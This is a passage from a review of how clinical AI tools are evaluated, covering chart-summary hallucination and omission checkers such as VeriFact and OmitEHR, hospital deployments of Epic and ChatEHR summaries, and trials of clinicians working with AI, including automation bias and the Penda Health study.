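Two good doctors summarising the chart of the woman with the lisinopril cough would choose different facts. One might start with the cough and the rash from losartan, and the other might write more about her kidney function. Either summary could work well for the next doctor.

The facts a summary should include also depend on who is reading it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego on an early summary tool from Epic, the leading supplier of EHRs. One physician objected that a summary listed bunions, chickenpox and infertility, which were unrelated to the patient's colonoscopy. A family doctor taking over her care might have wanted some of those facts. The tool used the same fixed prompt for emergency and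 primary care physicians, and Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions users reported.

An older way to score summaries is to have a clinician write a reference summary and count how many of its words also appear in the model's summary. If the reference contains the sentence "She developed a rash on losartan in 2019," the model's summary gets credit for each of those words it includes.

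| Model's sentence | Words shared with the reference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She developed no rash on losartan in 2019. | 7 of 8 | No |
| Allergic skin reaction to losartan seven years ago. | 1 of 8 | Yes |

Scores that compare a summary's words with those in a doctor's summary can give a dangerous sentence almost full marks and a correct one almost none. Scores that compare meanings reduce this problem, but they still use one doctor's choice of facts as the standard.

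The clinician-written summary used as a reference can also be wrong. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* had clinicians rate AI and clinician summaries of the same simulated primary care records. The AI's summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', so scoring the AI on similarity to the clinicians' summaries would sometimes have rewarded it for repeating a mistake.

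### Checking a summary one claim at a time

Claim checking compares each statement in a summary with the patient's chart, so it doesn't need a reference summary. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

A language model first splits the summary into claims that each state one fact. For example, "The patient was extubated and transferred to the floor" becomes two claims. The model splits the patient's notes the same way, and the system stores the resulting facts in a searchable database. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version, along with the date and author type of each note. A judge model then compares the claim with these facts and labels it "supported" if the notes fully back it, "not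 supported" if they contradict it or back only part of it, or "not addressed" if they don't mention it.

Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a 77-year-old man who had an infected bile duct. The AI's summary of his stay contained 30 claims. VeriFact labelled 27 as supported (90%), two as not supported (7%) and one as not addressed (3%). The table shows the last three and one of the supported claims.

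| Claim in the summary | What the system found in the notes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | A physician's note records it | Supported |
| Doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock | Nurses wrote that it was for a procedure | Not supported |
| He had a history of cardiomyopathy | Extensive heart problems, but no mention of cardiomyopathy | Not supported |
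| He arrived with vomiting | No mention | Not addressed |

The third claim could equally have been labelled "not addressed", and VeriFact often differs from clinicians on which negative label to use. Combining the two labels raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points on human-written summaries. The percentages also count every claim equally, although a wrong reason for intubation could mislead the next doctor far more than an unrecorded bout of vomiting.

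Splitting can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't detect. A clinician should read a sample of the extracted claims before trusting the score.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from AI-written and human-written summaries for 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. On single-fact claims from the AI's summaries, the clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact agreed with their final consensus 88.8% of the time. On whole sentences, VeriFact agreed with the consensus 92.7% of the time.

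Chung and colleagues probably overstate VeriFact's ability when they suggest it is better at this work than the average clinician. Matching a consensus is easier than matching one person, as with the judges in GRAND-ROUNDS, and most claims in the AI's summaries were supported, so a checker could agree often while missing many errors. Agreement among the clinicians themselves was only 34% on single-fact claims from AI summaries that at least one of them had marked as not supported. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure somewhat, but a person still needs to look at what the checker flags.

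The checker will also flag a true statement if its search misses the one note that supports it. Agreement rose as VeriFact retrieved more facts, and it was still rising at 50, the most the team's hardware allowed. Searching the whole chart worked better than searching only the current admission.

VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true, including outdated text that someone copied forward and mistakes that a later note corrected. It would accept the false claim of a stroke from the earlier example once a doctor had pasted it into a visit note. It would also flag a true statement about something nobody had recorded in the chart, like the discussion of palliative care in the Brussels pilot.

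### Measuring what a summary leaves out

A claim checker tests only the statements in a summary, so it would give "58-year-old woman with high blood pressure" a perfect score even though the summary omits her rash. Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact doesn't address omissions.

This is a serious gap because omissions are common. The San Diego physicians commented on 147 summaries, mentioning missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. Some of those omissions occurred because the tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) and sometimes received just two notes. But users also reported that summaries left out facts that were in the notes the model had received, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*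 (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference in 100 emergency visits, with GPT-4 leaving out relevant information in 47% of its summaries and hallucinating in 42%. Both studies used old models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

One way to measure omissions is to ask clinicians to rate the whole summary. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, has nine items, most of them on a five-point scale. The "thorough" item covers omissions. Raters also judge whether the summary is accurate, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and free of stigmatising language, whether it cites its sources, and whether it combines the facts well enough to help plan care.

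The scale's developers tested it on 200 summaries, which seven physicians rated 779 times in total. The intraclass correlation was high, at 0.867, but that figure is for the average of several physicians' ratings. If each average included five physicians, the figure for a single physician would be about 0.57. Agreement was probably also easier because the developers had made some summaries bad on purpose, by telling the models to leave things out or add false information. A hospital that uses the scale should therefore have more than one person rate each summary.

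Rating each summary took about ten minutes, including reading the patient's notes, which were typically about 3,000 words long. At that pace, a chart as long as *Moby-Dick* would take more than 11 hours. Summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness, and raters disagreed more about those scores. Results from short charts are therefore likely to overstate performance on long ones.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief (2025)* describes a test in which clinicians list the key facts that a summary of a particular patient must contain, and a jury of several models checks for each one. For the woman with the cough, the list might include the rash from losartan, the date she started lisinopril and her latest kidney results. If the summary leaves out only the rash, the tester can identify that omission and fail the summary for it, whereas a low rating for thoroughness wouldn't show which fact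 was missing. But someone has to write a new list for every patient, so a hospital can only do this for a sample.

Software can also look for omissions by starting from the chart. *CARE (2026)* uses judge models to rate the importance of each sentence in the source notes and check whether the summary covers it. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover is a likely omission. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) object in *OmitEHR* that having a large model judge every sentence is expensive, and that such models' ratings of importance often differ from physicians'.

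OmitEHR learns what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before AI tools were common. GPT-5-mini marked which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays were included in the doctors' summaries. The team then trained a much smaller model to predict this for new patients. For each AI summary, the small model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would most likely include, and a judge model checks which of them are missing from the summary. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

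Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, or 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 for a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. However, both clinicians confirmed only 71 of the 141, so they disagreed about roughly half. The review also included no decoys, such as unimportant sentences or facts already in the summary, to test how readily the clinicians would confirm a candidate. The full number of omissions could be higher, because they reviewed only ten candidates per summary.

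A detector that learns from past summaries will also learn their omissions, and more data will not fix this. If a hospital's doctors have tended to leave out drug rashes, the detector will treat rashes as unimportant. A short list of facts that must always appear, such as allergies and blood thinners, would guard against this.

### Unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries

Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of VeriFact to check the summaries that Stanford clinicians requested from ChatEHR. This version splits the summary and the chart into overlapping 500-character pieces instead of single claims. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the chart with similar meanings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether they support every clinically relevant fact in that piece. If they don't, it writes one or two sentences explaining why. A second prompt sorts the problems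 in these explanations into hallucinations, which have no basis in the chart, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | Live use, September–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with one or none | 44% | 50% |

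The live summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, but half had at most one, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. The overall average therefore describes few of the summaries well. A hospital would learn more by reading the ones with the most unsupported claims and looking for what their charts or requests have in common.

Most of the errors the team reviewed from the pilot were of four kinds. The model put events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as lab results, said that the wrong person had done something, or inferred a care plan that the notes didn't contain. For example, it could describe tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. These errors are hard to spot because they use real details from the chart. If a summary puts a patient's rash before her first dose of losartan, both events are real, but the reader will conclude that the drug didn't cause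 the rash.

A tester could also use these four kinds to choose charts, such as those with two similar lab results from different dates, a drug that was stopped and restarted, or a specialist's suggestion that nobody acted on.

The 719 summaries came from a 10% sample of conversations, so the total number of unsupported claims can be estimated. ChatEHR gave 23,633 responses in those twelve weeks, and about 30% of them, or roughly 7,100, were summaries. At 2.33 unsupported claims each, these summaries would have contained about 16,500, or nearly 200 a day.

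Most of these were probably harmless. The second prompt also asked the model to rate the worst harm each summary could cause, from none to death, but Shah and colleagues don't report the ratings. Without them, a note credited to the wrong doctor counts the same as a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

The total also depends on the checker, and the team reports no comparison of its simplified checker with clinicians. The count could be too high. If a typical summary contained 40 facts and the checker wrongly flagged 3% of them, false alarms would make up about half of the 2.33. The count could also be too low, because a one- or two-sentence explanation may mention only the worst of several errors, and the figure excludes omissions.

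### The Epic tool at seven hospitals

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on a newer Epic summary tool. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters across a system of seven hospitals. The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single claims and looks for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or on average about seven of the 60 claims in each summary.

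Yesil Science writes that nearly one in eight facts was "fabricated", which goes further than the evidence. In the comparison with physicians, the detector was wrong on about nine of 295 claims. If all nine were false alarms and the detector made such errors at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7%. If all nine were missed errors, it would be about 14.8%. Even this range may be too narrow, because the comparison covered only five summaries, too few to show how the detector handles different kinds of patients.

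The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another and many contain nothing that a summary needs, so a low percentage isn't necessarily a problem, but it makes the choice of notes critical. If the tool picked notes at random, a fact that appears in a single note, like the woman's rash, would have about a 6% chance of reaching the model. Tools don't pick at random, and one that favours recent notes could be even less likely to include a rash from 2019. A claim checker would not detect the omission, because the statements in the summary could all be true.

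The researchers also had the tool write some summaries a second time. Of 385 pairs, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning, so about six in ten differed in meaning. Some differences may have been harmless, such as including different minor details. But two doctors could open the same chart and read different accounts of the patient, and a test that generates each summary only once would miss this. Testers should generate several summaries per chart and check whether the critical facts appear in all of them.

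Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little checking, which is too many if the detector is even roughly accurate.

### Why the two error rates can't be compared

The figures don't show that the Epic tool, with about seven flagged claims per summary, is three times as bad as ChatEHR, with 2.33. The Epic detector examined single facts, while ChatEHR's checker examined blocks of text and counted the problems in a short explanation, which would tend to give a lower number. The summaries may also have differed in length. A summary with three errors in 60 claims has a lower error rate (5%) than one with two errors in 20 claims (10%), but it gives the reader more false statements. The patients and the requests differed too. ChatEHR users typed their own questions and chose which records to load.

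The instructions given to a judge model can greatly change the hallucination rate it measures. *Beyond Literal Summarization (2026)* used a judge model to check AI-written visit notes against transcripts of 100 consultations. When the judge accepted only what the transcript literally stated, it flagged 35.2% of the content as hallucinated. When its instructions allowed reasonable clinical inferences, it flagged 9.1% of the content in the same notes. Human annotators flagged 10.4%, which is close to the rate under the looser instructions, but the judge and the annotators may not have flagged the same statements.

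A hospital choosing between two tools should run both on the same charts with the same request, and check both sets of summaries with the same checker and rules. Clinicians should then review a sample of the claims the checker passed as well as those it flagged, without knowing which tool wrote them.

### How the purpose sets the standard

Before building the chat window, Shah and colleagues ran two summary pilots between February and October 2024. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, the model used a year of notes to summarise the histories of 29 patients before their visits. Two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other pilot, the model drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from that shift's vital signs, drugs and measurements. Six nurses rated the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm, and one-eighth were usable.

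Both pilots were small and used models from 2024, so the exact shares mean little now, but the gap between them is still instructive. A specialist preparing for a visit wants to know why the patient is coming, which treatments they have tried and what the scans showed. A summary that gives a date as "spring 2023" instead of April will probably do. A nurse taking over a shift needs the latest blood pressure and the time of the last painkiller dose, and a summary that gets either wrong is worse than no summary. The nursing drafts also relied on tables of numbers, and mixing up numbers was a common error in ChatEHR's later pilot.

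A nursing handover tool in Taiwan had the same problem. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to check each note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and now copy the numbers directly from the record. They kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

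A team should therefore set a separate pass mark for each kind of summary, based on the use specification. The nurses' summary could fail for any wrong number or time from the current shift. The clinic's might fail for a missing referral reason but not for a vague date. The team could also consider whether a language model should handle every part of the summary, since ordinary software can copy a blood pressure without error.

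### Discharge summaries

A patient's next doctors use the discharge summary to learn what happened in hospital. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week trial of a tool called MedAgentBrief, in which 11 hospital physicians received AI-written drafts by email every morning and were free to ignore them. Each draft had one line on why the patient had come in, an overview of the stay and a section for each diagnosis.

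According to TechTarget, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest note, revised it by going through the other notes in date order, and then cross-checked the text and added citations. The date-order step should help it get the order of events right, which was one of the weaknesses in ChatEHR's summaries, though the trial didn't test that separately.

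epocrates reports that physicians used some of the AI's text for 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and rated 88 as having no potential for harm. One was likely to cause moderate harm, and none was likely to cause severe harm or death. Missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%.

These physicians were unusually good judges because they had treated the patients and could notice a missing fact without rereading the chart. Their ratings apply to drafts that will be corrected by a doctor who has treated the patient, and may be too lenient for summaries read by someone who has never met the patient. The trial also had no comparison group, and if the physicians chose which summaries to comment on, those 100 summaries may not be typical.

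The 25% looks much better than the 5.6 omissions per summary that Lin and colleagues found in hospital-course summaries, also written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts and patients differed, but the method of finding omissions probably explains much of the gap. The Stanford physicians reported what they noticed during a working day, while Lin and colleagues' reviewers checked a list of ten candidate omissions for each summary. A hospital that relies on spontaneous complaints will find far fewer omissions than one that searches for them.

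The amount of editing is an even less reliable measure. NYU Langone, a New York health system, tried an AI tool in its EHR on 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents changed a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, which on its own would suggest that the AI's were better. But when senior physicians reviewed the notes, they flagged more inaccuracies in those that started as AI drafts.

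## Testing clinicians and AI together

A model can do well alone and still fail to help the person using it. Suppose a doctor treating the woman with the lisinopril cough asks an assistant what to prescribe instead. If the doctor forgets to mention that losartan gave her a rash, the model may recommend losartan, even if it would have avoided the drug given her full history. The doctor may also dismiss good advice, or follow bad advice because it sounds sensible. Even when the advice is right, checking it may take longer than looking up the answer. Only a test that includes the doctor can measure these problems, and there are four common ways to run one.

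| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on written cases | Half the clinicians get the AI tool, and graders score everyone's answers without knowing who had it | Whether access to the tool changes decisions | The cases arrive already written up, and no patient is affected |
| Crossover study | Each clinician does some cases with the tool and some without | Differences in time and quality, with few participants | Practice in the first half can affect the second |
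| Simulation with planted errors | Testers put known errors into the AI's output and count how many survive the clinician's review | How many errors clinicians catch | People may be more or less careful in a test than at work |
| Trial in live care | Some clinicians, chosen at random, get the tool for their ordinary work | Effects on use, time and patients | Rare harms can escape even a large trial |

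### Diagnosis and management

The best-known trial on written cases took place in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

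Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet physicians with access to it gained little or nothing.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of the gap, because they had refined their own prompt for GPT-4 while the physicians wrote theirs without training. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have contributed, because it gave points for listing findings, which favours long answers.

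This trial is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is long outdated, and 29 of the 50 physicians had used chatbots like it less than once a month, if at all.

A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases about managing patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (the plausible range was 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. The ranges for the two trials overlap, so AI may help as much with diagnosis as with management. Some of the gain in management scores may also come from the extra time.

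A newer study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested AI assistance with real patients in Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians later read a sample of the notes without knowing which plans were AI-assisted, and they preferred the ones that were. But physicians at the clinics, who had examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. AI can improve how a plan reads without improving the patient's care, so a trial that grades only written answers may overstate the benefit.

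Faster work doesn't always mean better decisions. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

### Chart work

Duke Health built a tool called Scout that searches a patient's record and answers questions, linking each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested it with 20 physicians, nurses and other staff in seven specialties. In each specialty, a senior physician wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a patient's case for a cancer meeting, and chose ten charts. Each participant did the task for five charts with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, with the starting system chosen at random.

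The typical time per chart fell 37.6%, from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. The 6.0 minutes included writing the request and waiting for the answer, and participants were instructed to check their work. They also rated their workload lower, at an average of 24 out of 100 instead of 33.

The senior physicians then graded the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout. The researchers wanted to show that work done with Scout was non-inferior, meaning that it scored no more than half a point below work done the ordinary way, a margin set in advance. It met that standard for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and scored 0.84 points higher on completeness.

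The half-point margin was more generous than it sounds. On the accuracy scale, 8 meant no clinically significant errors and 7 meant an error of moderate importance, so an average drop of half a point could mean that half of the outputs had gained such an error. The estimated change in accuracy was an improvement of 0.2 points, but the plausible range included a drop of 0.2, equivalent to one output in five falling from 8 to 7.

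Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, but the graders did not rate it lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident in facts they find themselves. None of the participants already knew the patients, so the time saved is more relevant to a doctor taking over a patient's care than to one who has treated the patient for years. The researchers planted no errors in the answers, so the study can't show how carefully participants checked them.

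### Drafted messages and over-reliance

Many health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit and send. A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in these drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. The errors were a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

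PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use. A hospital that asked these physicians whether the tool was safe would have been wrongly reassured.

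However, all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes when writing their own replies. Some might have taken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug without AI. A second group replying without drafts would show how many errors came from the tool. The share of faulty drafts (22%) also matters. The researchers argue that people become less watchful when a tool is usually right, so doctors could miss an even larger share of errors if a better tool made fewer of them.

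Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting AI output without enough checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them ten times as likely to decide correctly (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output. Showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

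The timing of advice may also matter, because a doctor who sees a suggestion early has had less time to form an independent opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a tool that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, and found signs of over-reliance.

Over-reliance is harder to detect in live care because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, looked for it indirectly. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and some of the specialists received its assessment. The researchers then checked whether a computer could use the specialists' notes to identify which of them had received it. The computer did little better than chance, which suggests that the specialists weren't copying the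 chatbot, but the result would look the same if they had ignored its assessment.

Drafted replies may also save less time than people expect. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and saved time only in some cases. C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 messages, which found that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The drafts often left out necessary follow-up questions for the patient, and a doctor who has to add them must still think through the whole case.

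### Live care at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and gives advice without being asked, including a red alert for anything it classifies as wrong or harmful.

An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Penda had encouraged them to use it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between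 April and July 2025.

Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which saw 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the others. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. The plausible range for the adjusted result runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

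As in Nigeria, the written record improved more clearly than the care. Notes written with AI were better, and reviewers were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But the trial found no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or cared for malnourished children.

The red alerts suggest one reason. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Here, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice, the opposite of what happened in the message simulation. A better model would not necessarily fix this, but clearer alerts or more training might.

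The outcome may also have missed some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda officer says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. A child sent home with an undetected heart defect may seem fine 14 days later, so the trial would probably not have counted the missed diagnosis as a treatment failure. But one case can't show how often the tool helps. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

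### A chart-summary trial at UCLA

In early 2026, UCLA tested Epic's AI chart summaries with 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties. Half got the tool for 90 days and half worked as usual. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 74,474 summaries and that clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. That is about 10,600 summaries, or fewer than one a day for each clinician with the tool. The share of summaries they interacted with fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third.

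The tool saved an average of 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, but clinicians who had it rated their task load 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, and their burnout scores also fell slightly. They knew they had the tool and rated their own workload, so some of this improvement may reflect their expectations. Some clinicians may also have read summaries on the screen without clicking on anything, which a usage log might not record.

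Yesil Science concludes that clinicians rejected the tool because they didn't trust it. More than half (57.1%) raised concerns about accuracy or other limitations, but about two-thirds were still using it at least occasionally in the third month. Another possibility is that clinicians needed a summary only for complicated or unfamiliar patients. A team could test this by comparing use for new patients with use for patients the clinician already knew. A low overall share of summaries opened would matter much less if clinicians opened most of those for new patients.

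### What to measure

| Use | Final result | Time | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting diagnoses or treatments | The doctor's decision after seeing the advice | From the first question to the decision | Wrong decisions that the advice corrected, and right ones that it spoiled |
| Summarising a chart | What the doctor believes about the patient, and what goes into the note | Reading the summary, opening its sources and searching the chart | False statements and omissions that the doctor noticed or missed |
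| Drafting replies | The message the patient receives | Reading the patient's message, and reading and editing the draft | Faulty drafts that the doctor corrected, and those that went out still wrong |
| Giving alerts during a visit | The treatment given and the patient's recovery | The whole visit | Good alerts ignored and bad alerts followed |

For diagnosis, the doctor should record an answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose doctors get 70 of 100 cases right alone and 74 right after seeing the advice. The AI may have corrected four wrong answers and spoiled none, or corrected 12 and spoiled eight. In the second case, the AI's mistakes are misleading doctors who would otherwise have been right. Presenting the advice less confidently, or only after the doctor commits to an answer, might help.

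Evaluators should also measure the time clinicians spend, because clinicians' own estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. In the Stanford trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries described earlier, nearly a third of clinicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget. The measured average was 2.9 minutes, and the researchers found no significant saving.

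Studies need to report time and errors together, since the easiest way to save time is to stop checking the AI's output. A doctor who sends every draft unread will look efficient if the study measures only time. Planting a few errors in a crossover study like Duke's would show whether the fastest participants also missed the most errors.

### Can trials keep up with new models?

Developers release new models every few months, so a trial's results may describe a tool that nobody uses any more. The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, but the paper wasn't accepted until June 2026, by which time much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for the time of the trial, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

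An old trial's results may not hold for a new model, but its findings about how clinicians use AI may last longer. In the first Goh trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, yet physicians gained almost nothing from using it. A perfect model would have scored only eight points higher, so a weak model was not the main problem. But clinicians' habits also change. Doctors who now use AI every week may get more out of it than doctors did in 2023, or they may check it less.

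Trials can also be faster. The UCLA trial began on 23 February 2026, according to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*, and its results appeared as a preprint about six months later. UCLA ran the trial before giving the tool to everyone. Any hospital that plans to introduce a tool in stages can run a similar trial by randomly choosing who gets it first.

Small studies are even faster. At the typical times Gao and colleagues report, all 200 charts in the Scout study would have taken participants about 26 hours in total. A hospital could repeat a study of this size after each major update, using new charts so that participants don't remember the answers. To test drafted replies, it could use a simulated inbox like the one in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, which keeps test messages away from real patients. But small studies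 can't rule out rare harms, because those can take hundreds of cases to detect.

Between these studies, a team can retest the model alone. Duke keeps a set of answers that clinicians have checked and uses a judge model to look for new problems whenever Scout changes. People still have to review the judge's results. In a sample of 187 claims, the judge flagged 17 as unsupported, and 11 of those flags were wrong.

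The team can then combine the new model's error rate with an earlier measurement of the share of errors that doctors miss. Suppose a model makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 drafts and doctors miss two-thirds of them, so about seven reach patients. If an update reduces the errors to three, no more than three can reach patients, even if doctors miss them all. If it reduces them only to eight, about seven could still reach patients if doctors check less carefully and miss 90%. The team should repeat the test with doctors when the improvement is small, or when the new model makes different kinds of errors that may be harder to notice.

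### Simulated users

A cheaper proposal is to have a language model play the user. Simulated users can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and testers can control exactly how they behave. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used simulation to study patients who favour a particular diagnosis or describe their symptoms in a way that supports it. A team could test a clinical tool the same way, with simulated doctors who suggest a wrong diagnosis, leave out an allergy or type only a few words.

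There is much less evidence that simulated users can predict what real ones will do. In the trial by Bean and colleagues discussed earlier, members of the public did far worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone, and tests with simulated users did not predict how the real people failed. That trial didn't involve clinicians, and there seems to be no comparable check on simulated doctors. Real doctors might be easier to imitate than the public because they write more predictably, but it is harder to imitate how they read, trust and ignore advice.

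A developer who claims that simulated doctors behave like real ones could test that claim on a finished trial. In the first Goh trial, a simulated doctor who copied every answer from GPT-4 would score about 92%, and one who ignored it would score about 74%. The real doctors scored 76%. A useful simulation would have to come close to the real results of both this trial and the second, where GPT-4 did help, without the developer adjusting it to fit. Until simulated doctors pass such a test, they are better suited to finding faults in a tool than to estimating how much it will help.

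## Turning test results into repairs and new tests

Suppose 100 charts each mention a past drug reaction, and an AI tool leaves the reaction out of 40 of its summaries. This is reason enough not to use the tool, but the developer still doesn't know what to repair. The tool may be unable to open the note that records the reaction. It may be able to open the note but fail to select it, or it may read the note and still leave the reaction out. The summary looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

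### Sorting the errors

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the test. *MedCalc-Bench* has about 1,050 cases in which a model must calculate a medical score or measurement, such as kidney function, from a description of a patient. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) reviewed the cases with a clinician and removed 108 as outdated or inconsistent. A developer who tried to improve a model's results on those cases could have made the model worse.

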